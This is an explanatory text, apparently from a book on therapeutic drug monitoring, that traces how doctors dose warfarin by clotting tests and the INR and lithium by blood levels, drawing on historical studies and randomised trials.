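Warfarin slows blood clotting. Doctors prescribe it to people with a clot in a deep vein or in the lungs, and to people likely to form one because they have an artificial heart valve or atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets blood pool in the heart. Too little warfarin leaves them at risk of a stroke, and too much can make them bleed, in the worst case into the brain. Doctors adjust the dose by how long the blood takes to clot, rather than by the level of the drug in the blood, as they do with digoxin. Clotting time is closer to what matters to the patient than the drug's level is, but it takes days to respond fully to a new dose, and for decades different laboratories got different results when they measured it.

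### From spoiled hay to a human drug

In the 1920s, cattle in North America bled to death after eating mouldy sweet clover hay. Karl Link's group at the University of Wisconsin traced the bleeding to dicoumarol, which forms when microbes spoil the clover, and doctors began giving it to patients in 1941. Dicoumarol was too weak to be a good rat poison, so Link's group made about 150 related compounds, and number 42 became warfarin. As van Gorp and Schurgers (2015) recount in *New Insights into the Pros and Cons of the Clinical Use*, doctors were reluctant to give people a rat poison until an army conscript tried to kill himself with it in 1951. It worked so slowly that he had time to change his mind and go to hospital, where doctors gave him vitamin K and he recovered completely. The FDA approved warfarin for patients in 1954, according to *The association between warfarin usage and international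 normalized ratio increase*.

Vitamin K saved him because warfarin works by keeping the body short of it. The liver makes four clotting proteins, factors II, VII, IX and X, that work only after an enzyme has used vitamin K to modify them. Each modification leaves the vitamin inactive. A second enzyme, vitamin K epoxide reductase, restores it, so one molecule can be used about 500 times. Warfarin blocks this enzyme, so active vitamin K runs low and the liver releases clotting factors that don't work properly.

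Biochemists had linked warfarin to the recycling enzyme by the 1970s, but they could not identify the enzyme's components until 2004, half a century after the FDA approved the drug. Two groups then independently found the gene for one component, VKORC1. *Mutations in VKORC1 cause warfarin resistance and multiple coagulation factor deficiency* (Rost, Fregin and Ivaskevicius, 2004), from one of the groups, reported mutations in the gene both in people who resist warfarin and in people born with too little of several clotting factors.

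### Why the blood level is a poor guide

*Pharmacodynamic resistance to warfarin associated with a Val66Met substitution* (2004) describes four patients, out of 820, who needed more than 25 mg of warfarin a day, about five times an ordinary dose. Three had ordinary blood levels, between 0.7 and 2.3 milligrams per litre, so their bodies probably absorbed little of the drug or cleared it quickly. The fourth always had at least 5.7 milligrams per litre, more than twice the top of that range, but had a variant of VKORC1 and needed the high level. A doctor dosing by blood level would have cut this patient's dose and left the patient unprotected.

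Milder differences of this kind are common. Variants of VKORC1 explain up to 30 per cent of the variation in how people respond to warfarin and its relatives, according to *A C1173T Dimorphism in the VKORC1 Gene Determines Coumarin Sensitivity*. Someone who starts eating more leafy greens takes in more vitamin K and may need more warfarin, even though the amount of warfarin in the blood hasn't changed. Warfarin is also a mixture of two mirror-image forms, one about three times as potent as the other, according to Nutescu, Burnett and colleagues (2016) in *Pharmacology of anticoagulants used in the treatment of venous thromboembolism*. The liver clears the two forms at different speeds, so two patients with the same total level can have quite different amounts of the stronger one. A clotting test measures the combined effect of all these differences.

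### Why an early clotting test misleads

Warfarin reduces the supply of new clotting factors but does not affect those already in the blood, so its effect develops as the old ones disappear. Nutescu and colleagues give the factors' half-lives as 4 to 6 hours for factor VII, 21 to 30 for factor IX, 27 to 48 for factor X and 42 to 72 for factor II (prothrombin). Warfarin also reduces protein C, which restrains clotting and has a half-life of about 8 hours.

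Suppose that a dose of warfarin immediately cuts the supply of all five proteins to 30 per cent of normal. After time t, the level of each is then

level = 30 + 70 × 2^(−t/half-life)

| Protein | Half-life used | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 5 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor VII | 5 hours | 33% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Protein C | 8 hours | 39% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Factor IX | 24 hours | 65% | 39% | 32% | 30% |
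| Factor X | 36 hours | 74% | 48% | 37% | 31% |
| Factor II | 60 hours | 83% | 60% | 48% | 34% |

The usual test is the prothrombin time. A technician adds calcium and thromboplastin, a tissue extract that starts clotting, to the liquid part of the blood and times how long a clot takes to form. Factors II, VII and X all affect the result. On day 1 the clotting time is longer because factor VII has fallen almost as far as it will, but the patient still has 83 per cent of the normal prothrombin (factor II). Treatment therefore appears to be working before the patient has much protection.

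The patient may even clot more easily at first, since protein C falls long before most of the clotting factors do. Doctors therefore start people who already have a clot on a fast-acting drug such as heparin and continue it until warfarin takes effect. A Dutch trial published in 1992 tested whether they could skip heparin. It randomly assigned 120 outpatients with a clot in the leg to acenocoumarol, a relative of warfarin, either alone or with heparin at the start. Clots caused new symptoms in 12 of the 60 patients without heparin and 4 of the 60 with it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Scans also showed clots growing without symptoms in 40 per cent of the patients without heparin and 8 per cent of those with it, and the safety committee stopped the trial early.

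As with an early blood level, a doctor who acts on an early clotting test may raise the dose too soon. On day 3 in the example, much of the fall in prothrombin is still to come. The real delay is longer than in the table because warfarin takes days to build up. Nutescu and colleagues say the full effect takes at least three to seven days after the first dose or any dose change.

Doctors can shorten the wait for digoxin with a loading dose. This works badly for warfarin, because even a dose that stopped prothrombin production would not clear existing prothrombin any faster. It would instead deplete factor VII and protein C. *Anticoagulants*, a review of how doctors dose these drugs, links large first doses to both early clotting and more bleeding.

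### The same reading at different doses

In 1977 Russell Hull, who had recently joined McMaster University in Canada, told his colleague Jack Hirsh that a senior physician would not let him prescribe warfarin because it made patients bleed. The team tested the drug in two small trials, and the results supported the physician's concern. Seven of 33 patients on warfarin bled in the first trial and nine of 53 in the second. In *Solving the mystery of excessive warfarin-induced bleeding*, Hirsh (2014) describes presenting these results in London in 1980 to an audience that refused to believe them.

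The most vocal doubter was Leon Poller, who had spent more than a decade trying to standardise the clotting test in Britain. He and Hirsh compared their methods. Both used the prothrombin ratio, which is the patient's clotting time divided by a normal one. Poller aimed for 2.0 to 3.0 and Hirsh for 1.5 to 2.5. Poller's patients should therefore have been taking more warfarin, but they averaged 4 mg a day, while Hirsh's took over 5 mg.

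The explanation was the thromboplastin. Poller's laboratory supplied British hospitals with a preparation from human brain, while McMaster used Simplastin, a commercial product much less sensitive to warfarin's effect. A patient tested with Simplastin therefore had to take more warfarin to reach a given ratio.

Hirsh later worked out how this happened. In 1954 the American Heart Association recommended a ratio of 2.0 to 2.5, based on patients in a study led from New York. Laboratories there made their own sensitive reagent from human brain. During the 1960s, North American laboratories switched to less sensitive commercial reagents made from rabbit brain. Doctors kept aiming for similar ratios, and some raised their targets, so doses rose across the continent without anyone noticing. Hirsh calculates that the original recommendation corresponded to a ratio of about 1.3 with Simplastin.

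Standardising the dose would not have solved the problem. A survey of hospitals in 23 countries, published by Poller in 1982, found that North American centres gave higher doses and aimed for more intense treatment than European ones. But Hong Kong doctors gave much lower doses than doctors elsewhere to reach a comparable effect, because their patients responded differently.

Hull and colleagues then compared the two intensities directly. Their 1982 trial randomly assigned 96 patients with a clot in the deep veins of the upper leg to the usual Canadian regimen or to a lower intensity based on Poller's. The results after 12 weeks were:

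| | Usual intensity | Lower intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 49 | 47 |
| Average daily dose | 5.8 mg | 4.9 mg |
| Clotting time with Simplastin (normal 11 seconds) | 19.4 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Clotting time with the British reagent (normal 13 seconds) | 41 seconds | 26.9 seconds |
| Any bleeding | 11 (22%) | 2 (4%) |
| Major bleeding | 2 | 0 |
| New clot | 1 | 1 |

Patients on a dose about 16 per cent lower had less than a fifth as much bleeding. Most of the difference was in minor bleeding, and the trial was too small to establish that the lower dose prevented clots equally well. With one new clot among 47 patients, the true rate could have been as high as 11 per cent. A larger trial of people with heart valves made from animal tissue later gave similar results. Two patients in each group had major blood clots, while bleeding of any kind fell from 13.9 to 5.9 per cent with the lower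 dose.

### How the INR corrects for the reagent

The repair was the international normalized ratio (INR), which the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 1983. It converts a local reading into the ratio that a reference reagent would have given:

INR = (patient's time / normal time)^ISI

The reference reagent has an international sensitivity index (ISI) of 1.0, and a less sensitive reagent has a higher ISI. To find a reagent's ISI, a laboratory tests the same blood samples with that reagent and the reference reagent, then plots the logarithms of the clotting times against each other. The points fall close to a straight line, and its slope is the ISI. *Challenges in PT/INR harmonization across the total testing process* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that guidelines call for at least 20 samples from healthy people and 60 from patients on a steady dose.

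If a patient's blood clots in 18 seconds and the normal time is 12, the ratio is 1.5. If the laboratory's reagent has an ISI of 1.0, the INR is also 1.5, which is too low for most patients. If the ISI is 2.3, the INR is 1.5^2.3, or about 2.5, the middle of the usual target range of 2 to 3. A doctor who saw only the ratio could not tell whether to raise the dose or leave it alone.

The error grows as the ratio rises. *Trial of different intensities of anticoagulation in patients with prosthetic heart valves* (1990) randomly assigned 258 patients to a prothrombin ratio of 1.5 or 2.5. With the investigators' reagent, these ratios corresponded to INRs of 2.65 and 9. The two groups had clots at similar rates, 4.0 and 3.7 per 100 patients a year, but the higher-intensity group bled about twice as often. A ratio of 2.5 had been the top of McMaster's ordinary target range, and it sounds moderate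 compared with an INR of 9.

North American laboratories took more than a decade to adopt the new scale. Pathologists' organisations in the United States opposed it, and manufacturers did not want to pay to calibrate their reagents. McMaster's hospitals began reporting it in 1985, but a survey published in 1992 found that only 21 per cent of US hospitals were doing so. Hirsh toured American hospitals with a slide showing one blood sample that had given ratios from 1.3 to 4.0 with different reagents. Each ratio converted to an INR of 2.0. By 1995 most US laboratories had switched.

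INR results can still vary with the instrument and reagent. Some instruments detect the clot by its movement and others by the light passing through it, so laboratories need to check the ISI on their own equipment. The formula also assumes that warfarin or a related drug has lowered several clotting factors together. In people with chronic liver disease, the factors fall in a different pattern, and Zou and colleagues report that two reagents can then give INRs about 0.7 apart.

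Even the WHO's standards give slightly different results. *International collaborative study for the calibration of a proposed World Health Organization* standard reports that reagents calibrated against the human standard get a lower International Sensitivity Index (ISI) than those calibrated against the rabbit standard, and that the gap has widened each time the WHO replaced the standards. For this reason, the study calibrated its new human standard only against the previous human one.

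### How the target range was tested

The usual INR target of 2 to 3 is better supported than many target ranges for blood levels, because researchers have studied how INR readings relate to strokes and bleeding. *An Analysis of the Lowest Effective Intensity of Prophylactic Anticoagulation* (Hylek, Skates and colleagues, 1996) compared 74 people with atrial fibrillation who had a stroke while taking warfarin with 222 who did not. The odds of a stroke were twice as high at an INR of 1.7 as at 2.0, 3.3 times as high at 1.5 and six times as high at 1.3.

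The risk of bleeding inside the skull sets the upper limit on INR. In *Advanced Age, Anticoagulation Intensity, and Risk for Intracranial Hemorrhage*, Fang, Chang and colleagues (2004) compared 170 patients on warfarin who had such a bleed with 1,020 who did not. The odds of a bleed were 4.6 times as high at INRs of 3.5 to 3.9 as at 2.0 to 3.0. At INRs below 2.0, the odds were no lower than at 2.0 to 3.0. So a patient whose INR drops from 2.5 to 1.5 has a much higher risk of stroke and gains little or no protection from a brain bleed.

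Both studies were retrospective, and an illness that raises someone's INR might also make them bleed. But randomised trials of people who had already had a clot in a vein also support the lower limit. In one, people with a target INR of 1.5 to 2.0 had 2.6 new clots per 100 patients a year, against 7.2 on placebo. Another trial compared low and standard intensities directly. *Long-term management of venous thromboembolism* reports that the low intensity caused one extra clot for every 77 patients treated for a year. Major bleeding was about 1 per cent a year in both groups. Lowering the target seems to do patients little harm with digoxin, but with warfarin the harm depends on the target the doctor starts from.

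### Time in the target range

A single INR test covers only one day, so researchers judge control over months by estimating the share of time a patient spends in the target range. They usually assume that the INR moves in a straight line between tests. If a patient's INR is 1.6 on one visit and 2.6 ten days later, the line crosses 2.0, the bottom of the target range, on day 4, and the patient is counted as in range for six of the ten days, or 60 per cent. A day at an INR of 1.9 lowers this percentage as much as a day at 1.2.

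White, Gruber and colleagues (2007) examined 3,587 people with atrial fibrillation who took warfarin in two large trials. Among those whose INR was in range less than 60 per cent of the time, 4.2 per cent died each year and 3.9 per cent had a major bleed. Among those in range more than 75 per cent of the time, the figures were 1.7 and 1.6 per cent. Poor control probably accounts for part of the gap, but very ill people eat irregularly and take other drugs that disturb the INR, and they would be more likely to die even with good control.

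A comparison between clinics in the ACTIVE W trial partly addresses this problem. The trial randomly assigned 6,706 people with atrial fibrillation to warfarin (or a similar drug) or to aspirin plus clopidogrel, which interfere with clotting in another way and need no INR tests. Connolly, Pogue and colleagues (2008) split the clinics by how well they controlled the INR. At clinics with an average time in range of 65 per cent or more, patients on aspirin and clopidogrel had about twice as many strokes and other major vascular events as those on warfarin. At the remaining clinics the two treatments did about equally well, so warfarin brought little benefit for its added trouble and risk. Because each clinic had patients on both treatments, a sicker local population could not by itself explain the difference.

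Warfarin is hard to control in the first weeks. *Thromboembolic Prophylaxis in Total Joint Arthroplasty* describes patients who took it for about a month after a hip or knee replacement. On the fourth day after surgery, when the risk of clots was high, about 83 per cent of patients were outside the target range. Over the whole month, only about a third of readings were within it. Patients whose INR never rose above 2 had four to five times the risk of a clot.

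One simple part of the remedy is to give clinics written rules for when to change the warfarin dose and when to leave it alone. Investigators did this in a large trial of dabigatran, one of the newer drugs. Cardiovascular Business' *Struggling with warfarin?* reports that, among 6,022 patients, clinics that followed the rules more closely had better control of the INR.

### Patients who test themselves

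Frequent testing should help, because a patient who waits a month between tests can spend weeks out of range before anyone notices. Meters that need only a drop of blood from a fingertip have made it possible for patients to test weekly at home. Some patients only test and report the result to a clinic, while others also adjust their own dose.

The largest trial, THINRS (2010), assigned 2,922 American veterans who had shown they could use the meter to weekly tests at home or monthly tests at a clinic. Those who tested at home spent about four percentage points more time in range. They had 12 per cent fewer strokes, major bleeds and deaths, but the confidence interval ran from 25 per cent fewer to 4 per cent more. The clinics in the trial were good, which left less for home testing to improve.

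*Self-monitoring and self-management of oral anticoagulation* (Heneghan, Garcia-Alamino and colleagues, 2016) pooled 28 trials with 8,950 patients. Patients who tested their own blood had 42 per cent fewer clots than those under ordinary care, and about as much major bleeding. The reduction was 53 per cent for patients who also set their own doses and 31 per cent for those who only tested. Patients who agree to such a trial and complete the training are more capable than average, so the results may not apply to everyone on warfarin.

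Home test results also depend on the meter. In *Reliability of international normalised ratios from two point of care test systems*, Poller, Keown and colleagues compared two models in 600 patients at ten European centres and found that the average INRs from the two differed by 21.3 per cent. A patient whose INR was 2.5 on one meter might get 3.0 on the other.

### Choosing the first dose from genes

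Once researchers knew which genes affect warfarin, they could try to predict a patient's dose before the first tablet. The two main genes are VKORC1 and CYP2C9, which codes for the liver enzyme that breaks down the stronger form of the drug. Nutescu and colleagues estimate that together they explain 10 to 45 per cent of the variation in dose. Three large trials then tested whether using a patient's genes to set the first doses helps patients.

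| Trial | Patients | Method used for comparison | Main measure | With genes | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU-PACT (2013) | 455 | Standard starting doses | Time in range over 12 weeks | 67.4% | 60.3% |
| COAG (2013) | 1,015 | Formula using age, body size and similar facts | Time in range over 4 weeks | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| GIFT (2017) | 1,597 | Formula using age, body size and similar facts | INR of 4 or more, major bleeding, clot or death | 10.8% | 14.7% |

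EU-PACT and COAG, published together, had seemingly contradictory results, but they compared genetic dosing with different alternatives. In EU-PACT, the comparison group took standard doses regardless of body size, and most began with 10 mg on the first day. The genetic group's doses also accounted for age and body size, so part of that group's advantage may not have come from the genetic information. In COAG, both groups' doses accounted for such factors, and adding genetic information gave no benefit on average.

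Two other differences matter. EU-PACT had a rapid test that gave a result before the first dose, but in COAG only 45 per cent of patients' results arrived that early. Black patients made up 27 per cent of COAG, while nearly everyone in EU-PACT was white. In COAG, Black patients spent less time in range with gene-guided dosing (35.2 per cent) than with the ordinary formula (43.5 per cent). COAG tested for the CYP2C9 variants that are common in people of European descent. Nutescu and colleagues list four others that occur mainly in African Americans and also lower the dose a person needs. Someone with one of these variants would have looked normal in COAG's test, and the gene-guided formula would have recommended too much warfarin.

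GIFT used a formula for both groups, as COAG did, but found a benefit. Its patients were 65 or older and were having a hip or knee replacement, and about nine in ten were white. Doctors also used the genetic results for 11 days of dosing, compared with five in COAG. Most of the benefit came from fewer INR readings of 4 or more, which 6.9 per cent of patients had with gene-guided dosing and 9.8 per cent had without it. There were two major bleeds with gene-guided dosing and eight without, too few to measure the effect precisely, and nobody in either group died. An INR of 4 or more is a surrogate measure, but a reasonable one because brain bleeding rises sharply at that level.

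The trials support a modest benefit for patients whose variants the genetic test covers, if the result comes back in time. The benefit shrinks as treatment goes on, because after a few weeks of INR tests the doctor knows what dose the patient needs.

### Drugs that need no routine monitoring

Dabigatran, rivaroxaban, apixaban and edoxaban work directly on a clotting factor already in the blood. Dabigatran blocks the active form of factor II, and the other three block the active form of factor X. They take full effect within about four hours and have half-lives of 5 to 17 hours. Diet hardly changes their effect. Doctors choose from a few fixed doses based on facts such as age and kidney function, and don't routinely test the drug's effect.

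Ruff, Giugliano and colleagues (2014) pooled the four main trials comparing the newer drugs with warfarin in atrial fibrillation, which included 71,683 patients. At the standard doses, patients on the newer drugs had 19 per cent fewer strokes and clots elsewhere in the body, about half as many bleeds inside the skull and 10 per cent fewer deaths, but 25 per cent more bleeding in the gut. The newer drugs' safety advantage depended partly on how well doctors managed warfarin. Major bleeding was 31 per cent lower with the newer drugs at centres where patients on warfarin were in range less than 66 per cent of the time. At the other centres it was 7 per cent lower, a result compatible with no difference.

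In one of these trials, ROCKET AF, which compared rivaroxaban with warfarin, doctors measured INR with a portable meter that its maker later recalled because it could read too low. Doctors who trusted a falsely low reading would have given too much warfarin, which would make rivaroxaban look safer by comparison. The FDA re-examined the data and concluded in 2016 that the meter had made little difference to the trial's result.

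A fixed dose produces different blood levels in different people. The kidneys remove about 80 per cent of dabigatran, and Nutescu and colleagues report that total exposure to a given dose is about three times normal in people with moderate kidney impairment and six times normal in those with severe impairment. Reilly, Lehr and colleagues (2014) measured levels in 9,183 patients from RE-LY, the trial that led to dabigatran's approval for atrial fibrillation. Patients with higher levels had more major bleeding and those with lower levels had more strokes, which makes blood-level monitoring worth considering.

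That year, a public dispute began over whether doctors should measure dabigatran levels in patients' blood. Deborah Cohen, an investigative journalist at the *BMJ*, reported in *Dabigatran: how the drug company withheld important analyses* that the drug's maker, Boehringer Ingelheim, had estimated internally that adjusting doses by blood level could cut major bleeding by 30 to 40 per cent compared with well-controlled warfarin. The company had not shared these estimates with regulators. It replied that they came from simulations too unreliable to guide treatment.

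Cohen's case for disclosure is strong, because the company sold the drug partly on not needing tests and so had a reason to keep quiet about their value. The case for monitoring is less certain. Reilly and colleagues, several of whom worked for the company, concluded that no single range of levels suits everyone, because age and earlier strokes also change the risks. An 80-year-old with weak kidneys would have a high level and bleed easily, but might also be harmed most by a smaller dose. The RE-LY data have the same limitation as the re-analyses of digoxin, because nobody assigned patients to a blood level. A trial could randomly assign people to adjusted or fixed doses of dabigatran, but no large one has done so.

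### Who still needs warfarin

In RE-ALIGN (2013), doctors adjusted dabigatran by its blood level, but the trial went badly for other reasons. It compared the drug with warfarin in 252 people with mechanical heart valves. Investigators set the first dose by kidney function and raised it if the level just before the next dose was under 50 ng/ml. Nine of the 168 patients on dabigatran had a stroke, compared with none of the 84 on warfarin. Major bleeding affected 4 per cent of patients on dabigatran and 2 per cent on warfarin, and the investigators stopped the trial early. They had taken the target level from patients with atrial fibrillation, and clots on a mechanical valve may form differently. Patients on dabigatran had more bleeding as well as more strokes, which suggests that a higher target would not have helped.

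Apixaban also failed in people with mechanical valves. PROACT Xa (2023) compared it with warfarin in 863 people with a recent valve design, chosen because it seemed less likely to cause clots. Strokes and other clots occurred at a rate of 4.2 per cent a year on apixaban and 1.3 per cent on warfarin. People with mechanical valves therefore still need warfarin or a closely related drug.

Two other groups do better on warfarin than on rivaroxaban. The first is people with antiphospholipid syndrome, an immune disorder that causes clots. In the TRAPS trial (2018), which included 120 people with a high-risk form, 19 per cent of those on rivaroxaban had a clot, major bleed or death from these causes, compared with 3 per cent on warfarin. The second is people with atrial fibrillation and rheumatic heart disease, most of whom have a narrowed mitral valve. INVICTUS (2022) followed 4,531 of them. In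 the rivaroxaban group 552 died, compared with 442 on warfarin or a similar drug, even though the warfarin group was in range only about 56 to 65 per cent of the time. Most of the extra deaths were sudden or from heart failure, not from strokes, and the reason is still unclear. Monthly INR tests may have helped by bringing patients to a doctor more often.

Some older people who already take warfarin or a similar drug without trouble may also be better off staying on it. FRAIL-AF (2023) randomly assigned 1,330 frail people aged 75 or over with atrial fibrillation to continue such a drug or switch to a newer anticoagulant. Over a year, 15.3 per cent of those who switched had a significant bleed, compared with 9.4 per cent of those who stayed. All of them already tolerated the older drug, so the result does not apply to frail patients starting an anticoagulant for the first time.

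## Lithium and the harm that a normal blood level does not show

Lithium, a metal taken as a salt, calms mania and helps prevent further manic and depressive episodes in people with bipolar disorder. Doctors have no quick measure of its effect like the INR for warfarin, because months can pass between episodes even without treatment. They instead adjust the dose by the blood level, as with digoxin. Blood tests made lithium safe enough for general use, but they mainly protect against acute poisoning. Over the years, lithium can also damage the kidneys, thyroid and parathyroid glands even at blood levels in the target range, and doctors need other tests to find that damage.

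### How lithium came into psychiatry

In the late 1940s John Cade, a psychiatrist near Melbourne, was looking for a substance in patients' urine that might cause mania, so he injected urine and its components into guinea pigs. One component, uric acid, barely dissolves in water, so he used its most soluble salt, lithium urate. The animals became lethargic, and Cade thought the lithium had calmed them. Fountoulakis (2025), in *The Rise of a Legend*, thinks the lethargy was probably early poisoning, since other researchers could reproduce it only with large toxic doses.

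Cade took lithium himself for two weeks and then gave it to ten people with mania. He used the doses that nineteenth-century doctors had prescribed for gout and other illnesses they blamed on uric acid. In September 1949 he reported that all ten patients had improved, and five were well enough to go home.

The first of them, known as W.B., later took lithium irregularly. He was manic when he went without it, but the drug made him sick. In March 1950 Cade stopped the lithium because W.B. was vomiting and had become frail. By 3 May Cade judged the mania "as much a menace to life as any possible toxic effects of lithium", and he restarted the drug at 20 grains (about 1,300 mg) of lithium citrate three times a day, close to the dose he later called best for patients in general. Within two weeks W.B. was weak and miserable. Cade stopped the drug again, but W.B. fell into a near-coma, had three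 seizures and died on 23 May. Cade recorded lithium poisoning as the cause, never published a proper account of the death, and gave up working with lithium.

Americans with high blood pressure were also using lithium chloride in place of table salt, and nobody controlled how much they took. *Lithium orotate* describes widespread poisonings and several deaths, after which the FDA banned these salt substitutes.

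In Melbourne, Charles Noack and Edward Trautner continued where Cade had stopped. They began with his doses, watched closely for signs of poisoning, and measured lithium in the blood with a flame photometer, which identifies elements by the light they give off in a flame. None of their 100 patients died or had serious poisoning. The average level was about 1.0 millimole per litre (mmol/l), and the highest was 2.1, in a patient with no signs of poisoning. Noack and Trautner also cut or stopped the dose when symptoms appeared, so their results do not show how much the blood tests helped.

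The Danish doctor Mogens Schou then ran one of the first randomised trials in psychiatry, assigning some patients to lithium or placebo by coin toss. His 1954 report confirmed that lithium worked against mania. Blood levels usually ranged from 0.5 to 2.0, and like the Melbourne team, he found no strong link between the level and signs of toxicity. A more precise photometer, introduced in 1958, made blood tests practical for ordinary clinics.

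Doctors then disputed whether lithium could also prevent new episodes. In 1967 Schou and his colleague Poul Baastrup reported that patients had relapsed every eight months on average before treatment and only every 60 to 85 months on lithium. Two psychiatrists at the Maudsley Hospital in London objected that the study had no proper control group. Fountoulakis thinks their criticism of the method was probably right. Later trials, starting with a placebo-controlled one in 1970, nevertheless confirmed the benefit.

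### What lithium does in the brain

Researchers still disagree about how lithium works. The two main hypotheses concern enzymes that need magnesium, which lithium can displace.

One hypothesis is that lithium works by making nerve cells run short of inositol, a small sugar-like molecule they use to make chemical signals. Lithium blocks inositol monophosphatase, an enzyme that recycles inositol. Overactive cells use the most inositol, so they should run short first, which would explain why lithium affects them more than others. According to *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* (2025), this idea dominated lithium research for two decades. In its favor, lithium inhibits the enzyme at about 0.8 mmol/l, a level patients reach, and *Inositol Phosphates and Synthesizing Enzymes* reports that valproate and carbamazepine, two unrelated drugs for bipolar disorder, also lower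 inositol. But brain measurements conflict. *Neurobiology and Applications of Inositol in Psychiatry* cites one study in which lithium reduced inositol in patients with mania or milder elevated mood, and another that found no significant change in patients with bipolar depression.

The second hypothesis concerns the enzyme glycogen synthase kinase-3 (GSK-3). In 1996, two teams independently found that lithium inhibits it. *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* reports that GSK-3 acts on more than a hundred proteins. The enzyme therefore has many possible links to mood, and it is hard to establish which of them matters.

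*At 75 Years* argues against a third, older theory, that lithium works mainly by blocking a messenger called cyclic AMP. If it did, researchers should have been able to develop a useful drug that acts on cyclic AMP more specifically, and they have not. The same objection weakens the other two theories somewhat, since no drug designed to act on either enzyme has become a standard treatment for bipolar disorder. *Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder through an integrative biological lens* (2026) counts GSK-3 among the key mechanisms, while *Lithium-induced neuroprotection in bipolar disorder* (2025) accepts that the exact mechanism is still unclear.

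### Why doctors take the sample after 12 hours

As with other drugs, the timing of the blood sample matters. By convention, patients take lithium in the evening and give blood 12 hours later, before any morning dose. The level at 12 hours is not special in itself, but *Optimal timing for lithium levels* (Black, 2024) explains that almost all the published evidence on lithium doses comes from 12-hour samples, so a doctor needs one to compare a patient with that evidence.

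Suppose a patient's true 12-hour level is 0.70 and the patient gives blood six hours late. Lithium's half-life is about 24 hours in younger adults with healthy kidneys, so the reading would be about 0.59. A doctor aiming for 0.70 who mistook this for a 12-hour result would raise the dose by about a fifth, and the true level would rise to 0.83.

Late samples are common. Jacobsen, Kraft and colleagues (2025), in *Do Patients Comply With 12‐h Lithium Blood Level Timing?*, examined 287 blood tests from an American trial in which patients reported when they had taken their last dose. Only 55 per cent of the samples were taken 10 to 14 hours after that dose. Samples taken at 8 to 12 hours averaged 0.67 mmol/l and those taken at 14 to 16 hours averaged 0.45, although the doses were similar. That difference is larger than a six-hour delay would produce in the example, perhaps because patients with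 irregular habits also miss tablets.

Jacobsen and colleagues also analysed about 52,000 tests from a region of Denmark, and half were taken outside the same window. Here they knew only when patients were supposed to take their lithium. In tests ordered by psychiatric hospitals, the average level fell from 0.66 at 12 hours to 0.56 at 20 hours. In tests from private practices, mostly family doctors, it fell only from 0.66 to 0.63. The researchers suspect that some family doctors mistook late samples for 12-hour ones and raised the dose. Patients with very late samples also had more creatinine in their blood, a sign of weaker kidneys, which the researchers thought the higher doses might have caused. But weak kidneys also clear lithium slowly, so these patients would have had higher levels at 20 hours even on a correct dose.

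A correctly timed sample can also mislead. Nolen, Licht and colleagues (2019) warn in *What is the optimal serum level for lithium in the maintenance treatment* that young men with very efficient kidneys may have a low 12-hour level despite a high daily dose, because their levels vary so much over the day. Raising their dose until the morning level looks normal can poison them.

### When a correct dose becomes too high

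Lithium is one of the drugs whose dose doctors can adjust by simple proportion. If 800 mg a day gives a blood level of 0.5 mmol/l, reaching 0.7 mmol/l takes 800 × 0.7/0.5 = 1,120 mg a day. After five or six days on the new dose, or 10 to 12 if the patient is elderly or has poor kidney function, a second blood test confirms the level.

The calculation holds only while the kidneys clear lithium at the same rate. If clearance falls by 40 per cent, the same 1,120 mg dose raises the level from 0.7 to about 1.17 mmol/l (0.7/0.6). The half-life also lengthens from 24 hours to 40, so the level takes more than a week to settle. Two days after the change it would be about 0.96, which many doctors would accept. Returning to 0.7 would require a dose of 672 mg, less than the original 800. The same fall in clearance would take a patient who started at 0.9 to 1.5, which researchers commonly count as poisoning.

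Such falls happen because the kidneys handle lithium much like sodium, and retain more of both when the body is short of salt or water. Thiazide diuretics, ACE inhibitors and angiotensin receptor blockers, all used for high blood pressure, can raise lithium levels, and so can anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. Kidney disease, heart failure and dehydration from fever, vomiting or diarrhoea have the same effect. Lithium poisoning causes vomiting and diarrhoea, so a high level can lead to dehydration that raises it further.

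Low-sodium diets reduce lithium clearance, according to the medical news site MDedge. This probably helps explain why the salt substitutes were so dangerous, because people used them while trying to eat less sodium. Someone who starts a low-salt diet or a course of ibuprofen just after a routine lithium test may not have another test for three months.

### How the target range was tested

Alan Gelenberg and colleagues published the best-known trial of lithium levels in 1989. They randomly assigned 94 patients with bipolar disorder, all stable and able to tolerate lithium, to a level of either 0.8–1.0 or 0.4–0.6 mmol/l, and followed them for up to three and a half years. Patients in the lower group were 2.6 times as likely to relapse but had fewer side effects. The patients did not know their group, but the doctors who set the doses did. About 60 per cent completed the trial.

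The result was less decisive evidence for the higher range than it seemed, because many patients in the lower group had been on a higher level before the trial. The investigators lowered these patients' levels abruptly by replacing their 300 mg capsules with identical-looking 150 mg ones. Perlis, Sachs and colleagues (2002), in *Effect of Abrupt Change From Standard to Low Serum Levels of Lithium*, reanalysed the data to account for each patient's earlier level. They found that the combination of old and new levels predicted relapse, but the assigned level alone did not. Patients whose level had dropped abruptly did worst, while those who had been on a low level all along did about as well as those who stayed on a high one.

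As with the patients who stopped digoxin, the harm may have come from the withdrawal itself. Perlis and colleagues' groups were small, though, and only five patients had moved from a low level to a high one. Alternatively, some patients may have had higher levels before the trial because they had relapsed on lower ones, in which case even a slow reduction would have harmed them. A new trial could distinguish between these explanations by lowering some patients' doses abruptly and others' gradually, but it would expose patients to a risk that doctors now try to avoid.

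Nolen and colleagues, an international task force, looked for trials that compared fixed lithium levels in patients with bipolar disorder. No trial met all six of their original criteria, so they relaxed the criteria and accepted seven. Four of these found fewer relapses at higher levels, and three found no significant difference. The task force excluded several other trials because doctors tend to raise the dose when a patient keeps relapsing, so high levels are associated with poor results even if the higher dose is helping.

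One of the seven came from a trial of the drug quetiapine, in which an automatic system was supposed to alert doctors to adjust lithium doses until levels reached at least 0.6. The system apparently failed for 137 patients, which allowed the investigators to compare patients at different lithium levels with 404 on placebo.

| Lithium level (mmol/l) | Hazard ratio for relapse, compared with placebo | 95% confidence interval |
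|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.42–1.03 |
| 0.4 to under 0.6 | 1.05 | 0.67–1.63 |
| 0.6 to under 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.23–0.52 |
| 0.8 to under 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.14–0.42 |
| 1.0 to 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.21–1.22 |

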